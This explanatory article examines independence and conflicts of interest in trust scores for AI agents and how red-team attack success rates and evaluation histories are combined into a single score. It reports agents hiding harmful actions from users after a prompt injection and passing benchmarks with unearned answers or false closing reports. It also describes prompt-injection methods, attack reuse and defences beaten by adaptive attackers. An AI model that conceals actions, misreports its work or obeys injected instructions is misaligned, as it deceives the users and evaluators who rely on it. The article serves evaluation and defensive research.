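# Independence of evaluators in trust and reputation scoring for AI agents

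## What an agent trust score is and who has a stake in it

An agent trust score is a published number or grade that helps people and programs decide how far to rely on an AI agent. An agent here means an AI model, together with its instructions, tools and permissions, that can act for a user. Marketplaces, security companies and academic researchers produce such scores, and at least one insurer issues a certificate with a similar purpose. Some of these issuers earn money from the agents they score or from the companies that sell those agents. People in the field disagree about how much that matters and about who should do the scoring instead.

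A manufacturer looking for an agent to buy its spare parts might find two on an online marketplace, both able to compare suppliers' prices, negotiate and place orders. The marketplace gives one a trust score of 91 and the other 84. It built the higher-scoring agent and keeps the full price of each sale, but earns only a commission on the other. The higher-scoring agent may really be safer, because the marketplace knows its own product well and may have fixed faults that the rival's developer never found. But the marketplace may also have picked tests or weights that suit its own product, and the manufacturer cannot tell from the scores alone whether it did.

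The case is invented but close to existing practice. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already compare prices, negotiate terms and complete purchases. *The Agent Trust Score* (Baba, 2026) introduced a score from 0 to 100 for the agents on one small marketplace, which computes the score itself from their recorded behavior. The example differs in that the marketplace also sells an agent of its own.

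### Tests, records and thresholds

Much of the evidence for a score comes from red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to expose its flaws. A red team might try prompt injection, for example by hiding an instruction in a supplier's price list and watching whether the purchasing agent obeys it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their harmful goal. Because agents change, a careful issuer also keeps an evaluation history, a dated record of each test, its results and the version tested. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry of agents that ties each piece of evidence to one version of an agent and keeps a log of changes that accepts additions but no deletions.

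An agent's reputation is the record of its past conduct as reported by those who dealt with it, so it comes from use rather than from tests. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, keeps reputation separate from scores. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the ERC-8004 registry makes feedback public but stores no official score, so anyone reading the record must choose how to combine it into one. A reader who averages every rating may get a different score for the same agent than a reader who excludes reviewers with no track record.

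*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as the private threshold that a delegator (whoever hands over the task) sets for a given task. An agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task. An agent can also build an excellent reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Ten thousand successful orders of printer paper are poor evidence that an agent can handle a contract for turbine blades, so the manufacturer may reasonably require a score of 95 for the blades and accept 70 for the paper.

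In this vocabulary, "trust score" is a slight misnomer. A marketplace can publish condensed evidence, but it can't publish the manufacturer's trust, because the threshold depends on how much a mistake would harm the manufacturer. The evidence often takes the form of a composite score, which combines several component scores into one. *AgentAudit* (2026), for instance, takes a weighted sum of ten.

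### Why a model's score does not carry over to the agent

The two purchasing agents the manufacturer is comparing could differ in safety even if both run on the same well-known model and that model has good published safety results. A model produces text, and an agent uses that text to do things. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) therefore treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. The harness is the software that controls what reaches the model and what the model can do.

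Instructions alone can change how a model behaves. A system card is a developer's published account of a product's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions that the company uses on its own chat site. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different sets of safeguards, so a score for "the model" would not identify which product it described.

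Tools give attackers more ways to reach an agent. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly in chat, but on 3.77% on average when the malicious instructions were in content that an agent processes. The figures come from different tests, so the ratio between them is only rough. The higher figure is the relevant one for a purchasing agent, because most of its work involves reading other people's content.

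An agent's resistance to attack also depends on the setting in which it works. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface the breach rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no prompt injections succeeded against the newer Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. But that result applies to Anthropic's own software, so a reseller who puts the same model into a home-made browser tool cannot claim it.

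An agent's permissions determine how much damage a failure can do. One agent might be allowed only to draft orders for a human to approve, while another can pay from the company's account. Attacks could succeed equally often against both and still do very different amounts of damage.

The harness seems to have a modest effect on average. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three agent frameworks and measured overall attack success rates of 40.0%, 45.8% and 48.6%. With at most 120 test cases per framework, these differences could be partly due to chance. The choice of model mattered more. Within a single framework, attack success rates ranged from 40% to 75% across five models.

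*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used a far larger sample of about 60,000 scored answers from six models, which answered both directly and inside three scaffolds (another word for harnesses). With two of the scaffolds, pooled results stayed within two percentage points of those for the models alone. The third, which splits a task into pieces and delegates them, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, but its effect varied between models. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's result by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

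Gringras measured properties such as bias and truthfulness, not purchases, and part of the drop seems to come from the scaffold stripping answer options out of multiple-choice questions. The numbers therefore do not carry over to a purchasing agent, but the same problem applies. Someone buying a particular agent cannot rely on the average effect being small, because the bare model's score does not predict even the direction of the change. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The same problem affects red-team results, since *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that attacks that work on a bare model do not reliably work on an agent that uses it.

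Buyers need results for the agent itself but can seldom get them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found agent-specific system cards for four. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Staufer complains in Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* that developers often treat work on the underlying model as enough and disclose little or nothing about how safe their agents are.

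### Five roles between the test and the decision

Five roles connect a red-team attempt to the manufacturer's decision to buy. The seller earns money when someone adopts the agent, and may be its developer, a reseller or a marketplace. The evaluator runs the tests. The score issuer turns the evidence into a score and publishes it. The payer funds the testing and scoring. The relying party acts on the score.

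The relying party can be a program as well as a person. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft standard for agent networks, proposes a trust score that accompanies an agent's identity, so that gateways and other agents can read it when they decide how much authority to grant. An earlier version of the draft, *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), also defines freshness as the age of a score when it is used. A human buyer might discount a score that is a year old or comes from the seller, but a program will do so only if someone has written that rule into it.

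One company can hold most of these roles. The marketplace in the example is the seller, evaluator, score issuer and payer for its own agent, and only the manufacturer is a separate party. AI developers are in nearly the same position when they publish system cards. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, with some external testers, and published the results itself.

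Roles overlap more in AIUC-1, a certificate for agents that the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The agent's vendor chooses which agent to submit and which auditor collects the evidence. The vendor also decides what counts as an agent, because the standard does not define the term.

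AIUC's founders reply that the insurance works in the buyer's favor because AIUC would bear the losses on a badly tested agent. This argument has some merit, since AIUC, as an insurer, is partly a relying party on its own certificate. The strength of this restraint depends on how much cover AIUC has sold on the agents it certifies, compared with what it earns from certifying them.

### Sellers, buyers and outsiders as scorers

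The seller is best placed to examine the agent. The NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, states that companies assessing themselves have better access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluations were more mature at the time than independent ones. It also warns that these companies may be more lenient than an outsider.

A buyer has no reason to overrate the product. The manufacturer could give both purchasing agents a month of dummy orders to test the exact configuration it plans to use, including its own added instructions, which no published score covers. Staufer and colleagues describe the agents that businesses assemble on platforms such as HubSpot's as a joint product, in which neither the platform nor the customer can fully see what the other contributed. But this testing takes time and specialists, and every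 other buyer would have to repeat it.

That leaves outsiders, a broad category. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists proposals for independent audits, private organizations that certify models against set requirements, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outsiders who work inside AI companies. It warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. NTIA considers independence crucial to public trust in evaluation results, but outsiders are not always independent. An independent scorer has no ties of money, ownership, career or access that give it a stake in the result.

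### What can tie an outsider to the result

Fees are the most obvious tie between an evaluator and a seller. If the seller pays for the score and can switch to another evaluator, a strict evaluator risks losing the next contract. *What to Make of AIUC-1* compares this arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings gradually rose.

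A scorer that holds shares in the seller, or belongs to the same parent company, gains from every sale for as long as that link lasts, no matter who paid for the tests.

A scorer's other business can give it an incentive to score harshly, whereas a fee from the agent's seller favors lenient scores. In *AIRQ* (2026), Adversa AI rated 100 agents, called the assessment independent and announced that 98% of them ship critically vulnerable. The finding may well be right, but the company also sells red-teaming and security software for agents, so it does better when buyers are worried.

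Career ties are harder to see because no contract records them. A tester who hopes to work for the seller, or who used to work there and has friends on the team, has a reason to soften a verdict even if neither the tester nor the tester's employer takes money from the seller.

Dependence on access is the tie most familiar from evaluations of frontier models, the most capable models of the leading AI companies. Before release, only the developer can give outsiders access, and it decides how long they have it and how much they see. An evaluator may worry that publishing an awkward finding will jeopardize future access. This applies only partly to an agent already on the market. Anyone can buy the purchasing agent and attack a test copy of it, but the seller still holds the logs and the hidden instructions, and it can close a troublesome tester's account.

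### Four views on who should score

Some people think sellers should score their own agents, since they know them best and can test each change before release. Others would leave scoring to evaluators with no commercial tie to the seller. A third group accepts raters paid by the seller, provided that binding rules govern their methods and conflicts of interest. Still others would publish every input and weight, as HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* proposes, so that anyone can recompute the score.

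## How red-team results and evaluation history become one score

Score issuers usually start with red-team results, add the agent's evaluation history, put each kind of evidence on a common scale, and combine the results with a formula. Each step involves choices, so one careful issuer can give an agent a high score while another gives it a low score based on the same evidence.

### What an attack success rate counts

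The meaning of an attack success rate depends on what the red team counted in the numerator and denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest in which 464 people used prompt injection to try to hijack agents running on 13 models. Of their 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

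The 3.2% success rate is based on all attempts. Participants could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. The success rate among submitted attacks is 12.8%.

In most scenarios, the organisers counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user no hint of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time but concealed it in only about half of those cases. A red team that counted every harmful action would have reported a rate nearly twice as high.

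A buyer might care more about how many scenarios an attacker can break at least once. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, failed on one attempt in 200, but it failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

These numbers mostly don't carry over to an agent on sale. The models ran in the organisers' test software, not in a product. The attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages real attackers seldom have, but they had only one turn to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real deployments.

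The contest was also not fully independent of AI companies, which sponsored it and helped design the scenarios. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. However, the organisers hid the models' names from participants, so attackers could not go easy on a model they favoured.

### How the number of tries changes the rate

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models. On a set of attacks drawn from that contest, models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the tested behaviours when the attacker had one query. With ten queries, the figure rose to nearly 100% for most models.

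If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published claim that one attack method, with a success rate of 89%, was better than another, with 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each harmful request and needed only one to work, while the second had a single try. To see how much repetition alone could achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to the model Llama 2 7B 50 times each, without any attack method, and found that 83% of the requests got at least one compliant answer. An earlier study had measured 31% for the same model with one try per request, though with a different judge.

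A red team can also count a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does to measure how dependable an attack is. For an attack that works half the time, ten attempts give a success rate of 99.9% under the "at least once" rule and 0.1% under the "every time" rule. A score issuer who receives only the percentage cannot tell which rule produced it.

### Why rates from different red teams do not compare

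The two public contests recorded nearly the same success rate per attempt, roughly 3.4% in the earlier one and 3.2% in the later one. These rates do not show whether agents improved in between, because the contests used different models, scenarios and definitions of success.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of rates requires the rates to estimate comparable quantities and each rate to be a valid measurement of its own quantity. A poor choice of test prompts can make a measurement invalid. One study used ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy. A model that answered the other nine would have looked dangerous even though those answers didn't clearly break the policy.

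Judging errors can also undermine validity. Red teams often use another AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that judge makes mistakes. If it catches a share h of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, then a system with a true attack success rate of r will have a measured rate of h × r + f × (1 − r). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge undercounts successes on one system and overcounts them on the other.

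The judge's false positives distort the measured attack success rate more as agents get safer. If attacks on an agent succeed 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of successful attacks but wrongly flags 2% of failed ones, the measured success rate is 2.9%. More than two thirds of the recorded successes are then failed attacks.

Red teams also differ in skill. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, attacked an agent working in a simulated Slack workspace. The best existing automatic method succeeded 58.3% of the time, and their own method, which learns from how far each failed attack got, succeeded 77.1% of the time. The agent was equally safe in both tests, so a seller who hired the weaker red team would have had a lower attack success rate to publish.

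An agent's score also depends on where the attacks came from. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and reran them on all of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the contest, failed 45% of the time in the rerun, less often than Qwen3 VL at 53%. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at rates between 44% and 81%. A seller who tests a strong agent with attacks collected from weak ones can therefore truthfully report an attack success rate of zero, even though that result is almost no evidence that the agent is secure.

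A low attack success rate may not reflect resistance. Zhu and Yang point out that a weak agent can escape an attack because it cannot carry out the attacker's instructions. A purchasing agent that cannot complete a bank transfer will not send money to a thief, but it will once its developer fixes the fault.

These problems mostly disappear when one red team tests several agents with the same attacks, budget and judge. They are worst when an issuer combines results from many sellers, each with its own testers, in one table.

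### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a red team attacks the manufacturer's purchasing agent 200 times and never succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of 200 failures in a row is (1 − p)^200. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, the agent would obey about 150 of 10,000 similarly hostile price lists.

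When every attack fails, the upper limit on the attack success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attacks in a row. Tests on that scale are not yet routine. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) reports more than 200 hostile prompts per model for the launch of RiskRubric, a public rating service for AI models.

Even the 1.5% limit is optimistic, because the calculation treats future attacks as random draws from the same pool as the test attacks. Real attackers choose their attacks, watch what happens and try again. At a true rate of 1.5%, an attacker with 200 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

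Attackers also reuse what works. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. For someone who has found a weakness in the purchasing agent, the chance of success therefore rises from 1.5% to nearer 50%, and they can use the same text against every company that bought the agent.

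Perfect results for a defence deserve the same caution. Zhu and Yang built a monitor that cut the success rate of their own attack method to 0.0%, but the monitor relied on patterns they had found with that method. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have since got past several whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

An issuer can estimate the effect of persistence without making every attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own chance of success. They describe the spread of those chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of requests that succeed at least once in N tries is then roughly

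1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The value of α sets the pace. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, and the rate climbs slowly as tries accumulate.

Feng and colleagues run a simulation with α = 0.4 and β = 4. At those values, about 9% of requests succeed on the first try, nearly three quarters within 100 tries, and 89% within 1,000. In their experiments, they used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

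Those experiments tested chat models that attackers tried to talk into giving harmful answers, and the fitted numbers hold only for the requests, attacks and judge used. An issuer would have to refit the curve for a purchasing agent, but could then publish separate figures for casual and determined attackers, whereas most scores now rest on a single figure.

### Adding the agent's history

A single test covers one moment, so issuers also want to use earlier tests and incidents. They can again use the Beta distribution, this time to describe their belief about one agent's breach rate. The issuer starts with a prior, an initial belief that acts like a few imaginary past results, with α breaches and β clean outcomes. After k breaches in n real trials, the updated belief is Beta(α + k, β + n − k), with mean (α + k) / (α + β + n).

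With α = β = 1, a clean run of 200 gives an estimated breach rate of 1/202, or 0.5%. Three breaches in 200 would give 4/202, or 2%. An issuer that subtracts the percentage from 100 would publish scores of 99.5 and 98. An agent with a score of 98 obeys about one hostile price list in 50, even though the score looks excellent.

Old results are weaker evidence about an agent that has changed since, so an issuer may give results less weight as they age. Suppose the purchasing agent passed 100 tests six months ago and has just failed 2 out of 20. If every test counts equally, the estimated breach rate is 3/122, or 2.5%. If a result loses half its weight every three months, the 100 old passes count as 25, and the estimate rises to 3/47, or 6.4%. With faster decay, the score reflects a new fault sooner but is based on less evidence.

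An issuer may also want a breach that empties the company's account to count for more than one that misspells a supplier's name. If each of the two recent breaches counts as five, the estimate in the same example becomes 11/55, or 20%. This figure combines how often the agent fails with how severe the failures are, so a buyer who reads it as "one attack in five succeeds" will be wrong. Publishing the raw rate next to the severity-weighted figure avoids the confusion.

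An agent with no record has only the prior, so with α = β = 1 its estimated breach rate is 50% and its score is 50. Hood's AGTP-TRUST, the draft standard for trust scores on agent networks, sets a similar starting point by definition. It uses a scale from 0 to 1, defines 0.50 as neutral and recommends that new agents start between 0.40 and 0.60.

The strength of the prior determines how quickly a newcomer can catch up. After one clean test, an agent that started with α = β = 1 scores 67, while one that started with α = β = 10 scores 52. A strong prior therefore protects established agents from new competitors, which suits a marketplace whose own agent is already established. Because new agents start at a neutral 50, an agent whose score has fallen below 50 does better by registering again under a new name, unless the issuer can link the new identity to the old one.

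### Whether the recorded passes were earned

Updating a score in this way assumes that each recorded success was real. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, checked that assumption for benchmark results. They reran the benchmark's own grading code to see whether it gave the same verdict, and traced each answer's source to see whether the agent had worked it out. They also looked for serious false claims in the agent's closing report, and had the agent repeat the task five times to see whether the result stayed in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

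On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 (42.2%) did.

The reasons differed by agent and benchmark. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the check on where its answers came from in 12 of its 18 passes. On Terminal-Bench, where much of the output is code and there are few values to copy or invent, the main reason was instability. The result changed band in repeat runs for 68 of the 180 passes. In a larger set of repeats on Agents' Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 tasks in at least one of five runs but only 12 of them in all five.

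Under the combined test, even a useful agent that passes a task nine times out of ten has a 41% chance of losing its pass by failing at least one of five repeats. The stability check also gives inconsistent results. In two rounds of repeats with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the same settings, 25% of tasks changed band in one and 46% in the other, a larger gap than the choice of tasks would explain.

However, the main finding does not depend on an AI judge. With only the regrading and the repeats, which follow fixed rules, 34 of the 84 passes and 90 of the 180 remained. For a score issuer, the practical lesson is to store "three passes out of five" in the evaluation history instead of "pass", because the Beta estimate can use the fuller record directly. Sediqin and colleagues studied ability, not safety, but a purchasing agent that resisted an attack once might also give way on the second try.

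### Sum, minimum or cap

The issuer usually combines the component scores with a weighted sum, multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. *AgentAudit*, which came out of an internship programme at India's IT ministry, has the following default weights.

| Component | What it checks | Weight | Can trigger the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | The agent still follows the user's instruction, not an attacker's | 15% | No |
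| Tool correctness | Tools return correct data | 15% | No |
| Planner | The plan is logical and efficient | 10% | No |
| Tool selection | The agent picks suitable tools | 10% | No |
| Tool invocation | The agent gives tools the right inputs | 10% | No |
| Alignment | The agent's safety reasoning holds up under questioning | 10% | No |
| Memory | The agent recalls stored facts correctly | 8% | No |
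| Tool faithfulness | The agent reports what its tools returned | 8% | Yes |
| Security | The agent resists six kinds of attack | 8% | Yes |
| Execution integrity | The agent works without unexplained detours | 6% | Yes |

In a weighted sum, high scores in some areas can offset low scores in others. Security makes up 8% of the total, so an agent whose security score drops from perfect to zero loses only eight points. *AgentAudit* therefore caps the composite score at 30 if the score for security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or below.

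The cap can change whether a manufacturer accepts an agent. Suppose the marketplace's own purchasing agent scores 97 on nine components and 22 on security, while the rival scores 84 on all ten. The weighted sums are 91 and 84, the same scores the manufacturer saw in the marketplace. The cap lowers the marketplace agent's score to 30, so a manufacturer that requires 70 for printer paper would have to reject an agent it would otherwise have accepted.

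| Formula | Marketplace's agent, security 22 | Same agent, security 30 | Rival, 84 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 91.0 | 91.6 | 84 |
| Weighted sum with cap | 30 | 91.6 | 84 |
| Minimum | 22 | 30 | 84 |

The middle column shows the weakness of a cap. An agent with 29.9 on security gets 30 overall, while one with 30 gets 91.6. Judges and red teams cannot measure security to a tenth of a point, so an agent near the cutoff will get one score or the other more or less by chance.

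Taking the minimum of all components removes the cliff and prevents a high score on one component from offsetting a low score on another. But it ignores every result except the worst, and with ten components the worst result is often a fluke. If each component has an independent 5% chance of a badly wrong measurement, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%.

Which components can trigger a cap matters as much as the cap itself. In *AgentAudit*, instruction integrity has the top weight, and a score near zero means an attacker's instruction replaced the user's, but that score cannot trigger a cap. An agent with zero on instruction integrity and 97 on every other component would get 82 overall. A successful attack would probably lower the security score too, but the formula does not guarantee it.

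Hood recommends gating, in which a low score on certain components dominates the total. The draft names provenance (how firmly the agent's identity is established) and attestation (technical evidence of what the agent executed), but gives no formula. One option is to multiply the weighted sum by the gating component. With security as the gate, the marketplace's agent would get 91 × 0.22, or 20, and a small error in measuring security would change the total only slightly. But the rival would also fall, from 84 to 71, although it has no serious flaw. The manufacturer would have to learn a new scale and reset its thresholds.

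### What happened when AgentAudit scored real models

The published trial of *AgentAudit* tested five models once on each of nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1, GPT-5 80.6, Sarvam 105B 57.6, Llama 3.3 70B 45.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 22.6.

Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap between the top two models comes from the cap. GPT-5 scored exactly 30 on two tasks, both of which contained attacks. On the other seven tasks it averaged 95.0, and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.6. Neither of the two capped runs was repeated, and given what Sediqin and colleagues found about repeat runs, the gap is weak evidence for preferring one model to the other.

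The email task gives more reason for doubt. *AgentAudit* gives each run a score and a behaviour class. It scored GPT-5's run 30 and classed it as "safe by incompetence", which means the agent escaped the attack because it failed to understand the task. It scored Claude Sonnet 5's run 91, yet classed it as "unsafe compliance", which means the agent understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. The classes and the scores cannot both be right. The classes look unreliable in any case, since both models also received "unsafe compliance" on a trip-planning task that contained no attack.

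Claude Sonnet 5 judged all 45 runs, including its own, and ranked first. The paper acknowledges this overlap, which is a small version of the problem with sellers who score their own agents. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether it changed the ranking. This kind of overlap doesn't always make the judge lenient. Sediqin and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their judge, and it flagged its sibling GPT-5.6 Sol for unearned answers more often than any other model on Agents' Last Exam. Human checkers upheld all 49 verdicts. Still, an issuer can easily avoid the question by choosing a judge from a company with no model in the comparison.

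The seller of a commercial agent can also limit how much of the score an outside issuer can compute. *AgentAudit* works from a full record of the agent's steps, and some sellers expose only part of it. Without the full record, the issuer cannot score planning, memory or tool invocation, which together make up 28% of the total.

### Who supplies the tests and the rules

RiskRubric shows how commercial interests enter a score even when a non-profit publishes it. At its launch in 2025, it rated models, not agents, and graded each from A to F on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) describes it as a joint project of the Alliance, a non-profit industry body, and the companies Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma Security. Noma sells a platform for securing AI models and agents.

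A second version, planned for the third quarter of 2026, was to extend the ratings to agents and to MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, explains that the Alliance will set the method and several organisations will run the tests, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk.

Two of these testers sell closely related products. PointGuard AI offers a security platform for companies that use AI. Tumeryk (2026) announced that its chief executive had co-written the concept paper for the new version, that its scanner had become an official source of scores, and that it was launching a service to assess AI systems for developers and vendors. Tumeryk thus helped write the rules, runs tests under them, and offers assessments to the businesses its tests cover.

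Testers have to keep their raw results for audit and produce stable scores when they repeat a test. They must also disclose when they score their own products or those of an affiliate, a rule that would apply to the marketplace in the manufacturer's example. But none of Catteddu's requirements covers testers who score a customer's product, which is the more likely conflict for a firm that sells assessments.

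The new version also adds a confidence index based on how many testers contributed to a score. Agreement between three testers is stronger evidence than one opinion if they look for different faults. It adds much less if all three run similar prompts or hope to sell to the same vendors, and the number of testers doesn't show which is the case.

The Alliance also changed the components. It dropped reputation, which had carried 5% of the weight, because that component mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. It added excessive agency, which checks whether a system stays within its assigned limits and carries 16%. Security fell from 25% to 20%, and the other four components now carry 16% each. If the formula is a plain weighted sum, a system with zero for security and full marks everywhere else would score 80, compared with 75 under the old weights. The near-equal weights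 are still a judgement, and they favour products that are good at everything except resisting attack.

An issuer's own rules can enter the score more directly. Hood warns against "reflexive" scores, which mainly record whether an agent obeys the issuer's policies. Such a score shows that the issuer trusts the agent, which the buyer could already infer from the issuer's catalogue, but not that the agent behaves well. For example, a marketplace might give points for using its payment system and logging format, and its own agent would receive all of those points.

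The draft recommends that issuers rely instead on observable evidence, such as how often an agent exceeded its permissions. It does not fully follow this advice, because its five named components include compliance with governance policy, alongside provenance, attestation, behavioural history and reputation among other agents. This may be unavoidable, because whether an agent exceeded its permissions also depends on who set them.

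### One number or several

Sediqin and colleagues publish each of their four checks separately instead of averaging them. A wrong answer, an unearned pass, a false report and an unstable result call for different responses, and an average hides which of them occurred. They call a result trusted only if it clears all four checks.

The results from *AgentAudit* illustrate how a single score loses information about why agents fail. Sarvam 105B and Llama 3.3 70B both had middling to low scores, but Sarvam more often understood a malicious instruction and obeyed it, while Llama more often failed to engage with the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last mainly because it handled tools badly. A buyer could make an agent built on Sarvam safer by restricting its permissions. That would do little for an agent built on Llama or Gemini, which would still not get the work done. A buyer who read the composite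 score as a measure of trust could conclude that all three have the same kind of problem to different degrees.

Defenders of a single number reply that buyers need one. A manufacturer choosing among 50 agents will not study 500 component scores, and it will calculate its own, worse total if the issuer doesn't provide one. The issuer can publish the component scores beside the total. *AgentAudit* does this and adds a confidence value for each component.

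This reply is a good one for human buyers, provided they can also see how the total was calculated. An example in Hood's draft shows a total of 0.78 next to components of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85, with a fifth left blank for lack of data. The plain average of the four is 0.825, so something in the formula lowered the total, but the example does not show what. The draft encourages issuers to publish a description of their method, but it also treats the scoring algorithm as their intellectual property.

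Programs are a harder case because, under the draft, automatic decisions use the total score unless the relying party applies its own weights. A gateway that checks only whether the total exceeds 0.70 will ignore the component scores, even if the issuer publishes them.

The buyer can fix this by adding a second rule. The manufacturer could require a security score of at least 60 as well as a total of at least 70. Its software would then reject the marketplace's agent, which scored 91 overall but 22 for security, even if the marketplace applied no cap.

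## When a model change makes a score out of date

Even a buyer with good rules relies on a score that describes the agent as it was when it was tested. The rival purchasing agent scored 84 overall and 84 for security, so it meets both of the manufacturer's thresholds. If its developer moves it to a newer model next month, both scores will describe a product that is no longer on sale. The new agent may be just as safe, but nobody will know until someone tests it again.

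### What can change under a score

A new model is the most obvious change, and it can alter behavior that has little to do with ability. Wu (2026), in *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*, sent several models identical error messages that contained a suggested correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the correction on its first try every time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so at most 11% of the time, because it tended to reject corrections that added fields missing from the original request. These are separate models rather than successive versions of one, but a seller makes the same kind of swap when upgrading an agent from a small model to a larger one.

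Changing an agent's instructions can matter as much as changing its model. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report by the developers of the health assistant Kicker, tested two edits to an assistant's instructions without changing the model or code. One edit encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers and keep its reports short. The other also pushed it to empty the inbox, share requested details and stop asking questions. On Qwen3-14B, violations such as unauthorised disclosure rose from 21 of 140 attack runs to 39 with the first edit and 55 with the second. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the edits caused at most one violation. The developers deliberately chose risky edits, so the size of the effect is not typical, although a product manager might ask for something like the first edit.

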